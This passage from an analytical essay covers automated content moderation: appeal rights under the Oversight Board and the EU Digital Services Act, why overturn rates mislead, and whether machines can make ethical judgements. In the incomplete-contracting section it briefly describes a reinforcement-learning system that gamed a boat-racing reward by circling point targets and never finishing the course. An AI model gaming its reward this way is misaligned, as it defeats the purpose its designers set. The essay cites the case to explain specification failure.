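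Most of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said they didn't understand their own bans or thought the reasons were wrong. The Board called these experiences anecdotal but took them seriously. It set out principles for Meta and other companies, several of which bear directly on appeals:

- Users should learn which rule they broke, and should keep access to the reasons and the appeal process after losing the account.
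- Companies should disclose whether automation played a part in the review or the penalty, and whether a government had asked for either.
- Users should be able to argue their case in writing, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire" that point to an exception.
- An appeal shouldn't put the same information through the same automated process again. Companies should prioritise human review for borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban.

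The last principle doesn't specify who decides which cases are borderline. If the software sends only cases with low confidence scores for review, its high-confidence mistakes will never reach a person. The classifier that removed the breast cancer post had correctly detected nipples, and a high nudity score would not have marked the case as doubtful. The user's explanation is a better trigger for human review because it can include facts that the software didn't use.

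The Board also wanted clearer guidance for the staff who decide on permanent bans. Meta told the Board that these staff consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board found so broad that two reviewers could reach different outcomes on the same facts. But it warned that overly prescriptive guidance would produce "robotic analysis" and cause reviewers to miss real threats. It recommended a more detailed framework that still leaves room for judgement.

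In January, Meta had promised on its page about the Oversight Board case to implement the decision. The Board upheld the ban, so implementing the decision required no change. WMAR-2 News reported that Meta had 60 days to answer the Board's recommendations, but the Board described its decision as a pilot with guiding principles and no formal recommendations. The deadline therefore doesn't seem to apply.

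The pilot also didn't give banned users a right to bring their cases to the Board. Board member McConnell wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Many are presumably fake, but even a tiny share of the total would be more cases than such a panel could hear.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another account case in December. Meta had closed an Instagram account after a human reviewer found that its profile picture, which showed Romanian fascist leaders, broke the company's rules. The account had posted nothing else, and its name contained a racial slur. Meta inferred the account's purpose from the picture, and the Board will consider how much context a reviewer needs before doing so. The Board says it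 expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases.

### Appeal rights in the European Union

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms must accept users' complaints free of charge for at least six months after removing a post or suspending an account. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and prohibits decisions made solely by automated means.

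"Supervise" could mean that a person reads every complaint, or only that a person oversees a system and examines some of its decisions, which would make the right much weaker. On either reading, a platform couldn't leave the decision entirely to software. Hanson ran her business from Portugal, so the Article presumably covered her appeal. The Act doesn't give American users such as Rastorfer this protection.

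Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified. They don't have to complain to the platform first, although Google suggests they may wish to. People whose reports a platform has rejected can use this route too. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex dispute. It charges users little or nothing, and the platform pays its fees.

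The weakness of Article 21 is that these bodies can't impose a binding settlement. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but can refuse to restore an account, and the user would then have to go to court. A ruling may still be useful as a reasoned opinion from someone who didn't write the platform's rules or train its reviewers.

### What overturn rates measure

Certified bodies must report the outcomes of their disputes to regulators every year, and platforms report the results of their own appeals. The share of decisions overturned on appeal is an unreliable measure of the overall error rate because, as with YouTube's removals in 2020, few people appeal, and those who do are not typical. The table shows two invented platforms that each remove a million posts and whose appeal reviewers never make a mistake.

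| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of wrongly treated users who appeal | 20% | 5% |
| Share of other users who appeal | 1% | 5% |
| Appeals | 19,500 | 50,000 |
| Decisions overturned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 20% |
| True error rate | 5% | 20% |

Platform A overturns more than half of the decisions that users appeal, yet it makes a quarter as many mistakes as Platform B. Its overturn rate is high because users with good cases are far more likely to appeal there. Clear explanations could have this effect, since users who understand that they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

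Disputes before outside bodies are even less typical. The user must know that the body exists and care enough to prepare a case, and many will already have lost an appeal to the platform. The platform may have corrected its most obvious mistakes during that appeal, which would lower the outside body's overturn rate. But people who persist after losing may have unusually strong cases, which would raise it. Users also choose which body to use, so one with a reputation for ruling against platforms could attract more cases.

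Real reviewers also make mistakes. If users had appealed the removal of all 1,000 flagged posts, the reviewer who judged for herself would have overturned 180 removals, although only 100 were wrong. The reviewer who deferred to every flag would have overturned none, and a company could have cited that result as proof that its moderation was perfect.

An overturn rate is more informative when all the appeals concern the same thing, as they did with the Colombian police cartoon.

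## What the errors show about automated ethical judgement

When software deletes a post, it applies somebody's view of what people should be allowed to say. Its errors are therefore evidence about how much of an ethical judgement a machine can take over. Some people who have studied these errors think the software isn't good enough yet. Others blame the attempt to turn a purpose into a written rule, or doubt that there is a right decision for every post. Others object to the way software silences people, even when it does so accurately.

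An episode from the pandemic gives each of these views some support. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks on 6 March 2020 to stop people from exploiting the emergency for profit. A month later, its automated systems were hindering volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' mask advertisements were still running. On 10 June Facebook said it would allow people to promote non-medical masks because official advice had changed. Many experts had been recommending masks well before then, but the World Health Organization had only just started to recommend them.

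### Errors that better software would remove

The optimistic view explains the volunteers' trouble well. Douek treats it as over-enforcement of the ban, so software that could tell a sewing group from a profiteer would have avoided the mistake and caught more of the scammers. Many moderation errors are similar. The classifier that removed the Brazilian breast cancer post failed to recognise the words at the top of the image. GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer replies to hate speech after researchers explained the difference between using an insult and mentioning it. In both cases, the post already contained the information needed for the right decision.

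Repairs to software also last. When an experienced reviewer burns out and leaves, her replacement has to learn the same lessons again, whereas a repaired model applies the repair to every later post. The software is worth using if its mistakes do less harm than those of the people who would otherwise make the decisions, often in a few seconds each.

Many people who do this work are less hopeful. Lindsay Blackwell, a researcher who has worked at Meta and Twitter, held six workshops with 33 of them in June and July 2022 for *Content Moderation Futures*. A data science manager at Twitter told her that software leaves the hardest cases to people, who have to interpret the guidelines themselves, and that at this point AI "reaches its prediction power plateau". Mark Handel, a researcher at Meta, said that coded language can change faster than people learn to detect it, and that friendly banter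 is sometimes hard to tell from real harm.

The workshops took place before ChatGPT came out, and language models can now recognise many quotations and exceptions that older classifiers missed. Whether a better model would help depends on why the present one fails. If it misses sarcasm, a better one may catch it. If the post doesn't show whether two people are friends, the model needs more information. If competent people who know all the facts still disagree, there is no agreed answer for a better model to learn.

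By June 2020, Facebook's main problem with masks had shifted from detection to deciding whether people should be promoting cloth masks at all, after months in which official bodies and many experts had given different advice. Even a perfect classifier would only have enforced whichever policy Facebook chose.

### Instructions that leave things out

Most of the engineering repairs assume that the written rule specifies the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that instructions to machines routinely fail to do this, and that better drafting can't completely solve the problem. They mainly discuss systems that learn from a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score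 highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the course.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares an AI system's reward with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what each side owes if a hurricane destroys the crop. Most of the causes of incompleteness that the paper lists have counterparts in content moderation.

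| Why contracts are incomplete | A similar case in moderation |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Meta's rule on manipulated media covered AI-made videos, and someone misled viewers by looping ordinary footage of Joe Biden |
| Covering every circumstance would cost too much | Ten yes-or-no conditions in a policy produce 1,024 combinations |
| A court couldn't verify the fact that matters | A sexual image doesn't show whether the person in it consented |
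| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Facebook relaxed its mask ban when official advice changed |
| The parties expect a third party to fill the gap | Meta asked the Oversight Board how to treat "shaheed" |
| One side benefits from silence or vagueness | Companies avoid explaining their moderation in case it helps people get around it, according to a workshop participant |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and ask why incomplete contracts work as well as they do. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person hired on the same terms will walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job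 or feel ashamed. Law and custom in effect add terms to her contract, and she can work out what they are.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that AI systems will need to predict, as people do, what a community would condemn. It argues that building in one community's values would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. In 2018 this was a proposal for research. Language models have since learned from huge amounts of text in which people blame and excuse one another, and their judgements of rule violations correlate closely with people's. A model told that a nudity rule exists to prevent sexual exploitation would probably leave up a breast cancer leaflet even if nobody had written an exception for it. Where a rule has left something out and almost everyone can see what its author would have wanted, stating the purpose may well be enough.

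Knowing every purpose involved is not enough when purposes conflict, because someone still has to decide which matters most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield change the story so that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and the worker should therefore break the vase if she has to. They then change it again so that the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

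The napalm photograph is a real case of this kind. Suppose Facebook prompts a model both to protect children from having naked pictures of them circulated without their consent and to let people discuss history. These two purposes conflict over this photograph. If Facebook added that consent always comes first, the model would remove the photograph, as the reviewers did. If it put history first, anyone could protect a picture of a naked child by adding a historical caption. A more careful order of priority would be another rule, and it would have gaps too.

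Facebook's published values have the same difficulty. In a 2019 statement that Douek quotes, the company said it limits expression in the service of authenticity, safety, privacy or dignity, but the quoted passage doesn't rank them. If nobody at the platform decides how to weigh such values, a language model will still produce an answer, and the weighting will come from its training.

Economists who study incomplete contracts pay a lot of attention to who has authority to decide what a contract leaves open. In the theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the value the two sides produce together. A platform can give authority over the gaps in its rules to its front-line reviewers, a specialist team, an outside board or a model. Under the old instruction on "shaheed", Meta gave its reviewers very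 little of this authority.

The theory also warns against rewarding only what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Jan Smole, who had managed moderation processes at TikTok, said in the workshops that moderators under pressure to meet productivity targets cut corners and make mistakes. A similar problem could arise with software if developers choose the model that scores highest on matching the written rule, since that score doesn't count rule errors.

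### Learning morality from examples

Developers could try to teach a model morality directly instead of writing better rules. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Delphi, a model that answers moral questions, which they describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on 1.7 million of crowdworkers' judgements about everyday situations, taken unchanged from existing datasets on subjects such as social norms, moral stories and prejudice.

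*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a later study of the views Delphi had learned, adds that one source of those views was a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. Delphi could answer an open question, respond yes or no to a statement, or compare two actions, and it gave its verdicts in phrases such as "it's rude". It did much better than GPT-3, an earlier general language model, which seemed to show that models need special training in morality. That comparison is now old, and current general models are much closer to human judgement than GPT-3 was.

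Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people believe about right and wrong. Normative ethics, by contrast, is the study of what is actually right or wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response to Delphi, argues that a model that issues moral judgements can't be purely descriptive, because its answers create and reinforce norms.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 crowdworkers think it rude to ignore a friend's phone call. Reporting that 70 per cent of them thought it rude describes their opinions, whereas saying "It's rude" gives a verdict and leaves out who answered and how many disagreed. The critics also objected to the developers' emphasis on the diversity of the judgements. Diversity is useful in a survey, but a single moral system built from the conflicting judgements of people with different moral views would contradict itself.

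Delphi's developers could fairly reply that predicting a common opinion is harmless, and sometimes useful, if readers treat it as a prediction. An author might want to know how many people will find a joke cruel before publishing it. But a platform that deletes the joke can't use that defence, because it has turned the prediction into a rule that the people who liked the joke must follow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal faces the same objection, since a machine that accurately predicts what a community would condemn may also be predicting its prejudices.

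### Posts without an agreed answer

A global platform also has to decide which community's condemnation to predict. Smole said that none of the big platforms has a community with agreed norms, although companies like to talk about their "community". An essay in the magazine Logic argues that platforms of this size are different in kind from what they once were, not just larger.

Several of the practitioners thought that disagreement limits accuracy. Kristen Vaccaro, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, said that people who look for agreement on what is toxic are asking for "a world without humans". Joseph Seering, then at Stanford, cited research by Gordon and colleagues on persistent disagreement among labellers, and concluded that beyond a certain level there is no objective truth for a model to match.

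More money wouldn't remove the limit. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, thought a platform would face conflicts between values even if it had enough well-paid, well-trained staff to check every post within seconds. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and volunteer moderator, gave the example of a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. Removing it strengthens American dominance over what people everywhere may say online, but if she leaves it up, many readers will see a misogynistic insult.

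The limit depends partly on how many people one rule has to cover. Suppose a platform has 50 American and 50 Australian users. Forty-five of the Americans want the word removed, and 45 of the Australians want it left alone. If one rule covers everybody, either decision satisfies 50 people. If each country has its own forum with its own rule, 90 are satisfied. Blackwell's participants favoured more local control for similar reasons. Local control works less well when Americans and Australians talk in the same thread, and it doesn't help the five people in each forum who disagree with the majority.

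Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, however. One workshop participant asked whether a platform should listen to a group of users who think child sexual abuse material is acceptable. It obviously shouldn't, and their dissent doesn't make the question a contested case. Some people are misinformed, and others have a selfish reason for their opinion. Disagreement limits the share of people whose views a decision can match, but counting opinions can't settle whether the decision is morally right.

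Disagreement also doesn't prevent a platform from applying its own rules accurately. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can bring labellers close to agreement. A platform that bans the swear word everywhere could enforce the ban with few mistakes and high precision. The Australians would still object to the rule itself.

A journalist in one workshop concluded that because there is no global set of values, platforms have to stop trying to please everybody and decide on their own values. But when a company chooses values on behalf of billions of people, those people can reasonably ask what entitles it to do so.

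### Being answerable for a removal

Some objections to automated moderation would apply even if it never made a mistake. One concerns upload filters, which check a post before anyone else can see it. *The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) reports that copyright holders and governments fighting terrorism have been among those calling for automated checks on what users post. Civil society groups, academics and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression have replied that upload filters threaten that freedom because they are a form of prior restraint, the legal term for stopping expression in advance rather than penalising it afterwards.

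The timing affects readers as well as the person who posts. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) argue that democracies need a space where people can dispute the limits of free speech, and that this space disappears when AI takes over from law. The filters apply formal definitions and aim for speed and minimal friction. Friction did some good in the case of the napalm photograph, because people saw the removal and protested until Facebook reversed it. If a filter had blocked the picture during upload, Tom Egeland could still have complained, but his readers would have had less reason to notice that anything was missing.

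This argument is much weaker for images of child abuse. Every viewing does further harm, almost nobody has a legitimate reason to post them, and the public doesn't need to see an image to debate the rule against it. The argument is strongest for satire, political speech and news pictures, where people often disagree about the limits and the rule may need to change.

Blackwell's participants were more concerned with explanations. Fiesler said TikTok once let users say why they were appealing but had since removed the option. Users might get a video back, or lose it for good, without learning which rule was at issue. A Meta product manager said that people don't have to agree with every decision if they respect how the company reached it. Another participant warned that improving detection often doesn't make people think the decisions are better, so platforms have to work on both detection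 and how people see their decisions.

These comments are mostly about whether users see moderation as legitimate, not whether it is. A company could make people feel heard with a polite message and a text box that nobody reads. A fairer test of legitimacy is whether an objection can change the result. Google's first reply to Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, failed that test because it gave him no reason he could respond to.

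Douek says that online speech governance used to treat an individual post as usually outweighing other interests. At the scale of a modern platform, every rule will produce mistakes, so she thinks the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. She also wants platforms to weigh speech openly against other interests and to give stronger justifications for greater restrictions. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) goes further, arguing that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre" and that regulators should look instead at decisions made before any particular case, such as how a company designs its systems.

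The low rate of appeals supports her argument, because an appeal can correct only a mistake that somebody contests. One change to a threshold can also affect more people than a year of appeals. A regulator could learn about uncontested mistakes by requiring a platform to check a random sample of its removals.

Douek had cited Kate Klonick's interviews with early moderation staff, and Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Much of her reply defends earlier researchers, who she says were already describing moderation as a complex system. Her main practical objection is that individual cases are parts of the system, so nobody can understand the whole without them. She fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives will undermine protections that users and campaigners have only recently won. She is also wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee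 the least visible parts of moderation.

The Colombian police cartoon supports both positions. Users won their appeals, but the faulty entry stayed in Meta's image bank, which is the kind of failure Douek describes. Yet one user's appeal to the Oversight Board led the company to correct the entry, which might otherwise have stayed there much longer. The two positions are also closer than the titles suggest. Klonick quotes Douek as saying that the tools for reform should expand "beyond individual error correction", which still allows for appeals.

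Douek's own reasoning also supports keeping them. Suppose a platform sets a low threshold to miss fewer violations, and the woman who quoted a stranger's insult loses her post as a result. The platform has chosen to make mistakes like this one to protect other people. She could see from a published error rate that the policy was reasonable overall, but that wouldn't restore her post or clear her record. If a policy that benefits others harms her, the platform owes her at least an easy way to have the mistake corrected.

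### What human reviewers would change

An error blamed on a machine may be one that people would have made too. One way to test this is to keep a platform's rules and procedures as they are and imagine replacing its present system with either software that applies the written rules perfectly or a staff of attentive people with plenty of time.

| Problem | Perfect software | Attentive people | What else has to change |
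|---|---|---|---|
| The breast cancer post disappears | Solved | Solved | Nothing |
| A brother's mourning post disappears because it contains "shaheed" | Remains | Remains | The rule |
| Reviewers disagree about the caption "Charming." | Same reading every time | Reading depends on the reviewer | Someone has to choose a reading and defend it |
| Google gives Mark no reason for refusing his appeal | Remains | Remains | The company's procedures |

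Only the first problem comes from the limits of the software, and a better model might solve it. The mourning post shows a limit of written rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's theory would predict that limit, since economists developed the theory to explain agreements between people. The last problem is legitimacy. People had reviewed Mark's photographs, but that didn't make Google any more answerable to him.

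The attentive staff are also imaginary. Blackwell cites research showing that the outsourced moderators who do most of this work typically review hundreds of items a day for low pay, and have to memorise complex policies that often change. Gilbert pointed out that they may not have access to the context they need. A fair comparison would be between real software and real moderators.

Automation makes some problems that human review also has worse. Suppose 60% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of joke and 40% would leave it up. If a different reviewer judges each of 1,000 such jokes, about 400 survive. A single model that has learned the majority's answer may remove all 1,000. The model treats similar jokes alike, which is fairer to the people who post them, but the minority's view no longer has any effect on the platform. Some variety could remain across platforms if they used different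 models, but there would be less if they all bought the same one.

Explanations for decisions may also become harder to get. Handel said in 2022 that hundreds of algorithms interact at a company like Meta in ways that even people inside the company don't understand, so nobody could explain why the system had made a particular decision. A language model can at least give a reason for its decision, but a reason written afterward may not be what led to the decision.

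A person can also object to a rule. A reviewer in Amman who had to remove a mourner's post could have told a supervisor that the rule was wrong, though perhaps no one would have acted on the objection. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook, said that working with the outsourcing sites was essential, but that performance reviews rewarded new features instead. A platform could ask both a language model and its reviewers to report posts where a rule's wording seems to conflict with its purpose. The reports would be useful only if they reached someone with the time to read them and the authority to change the rule.
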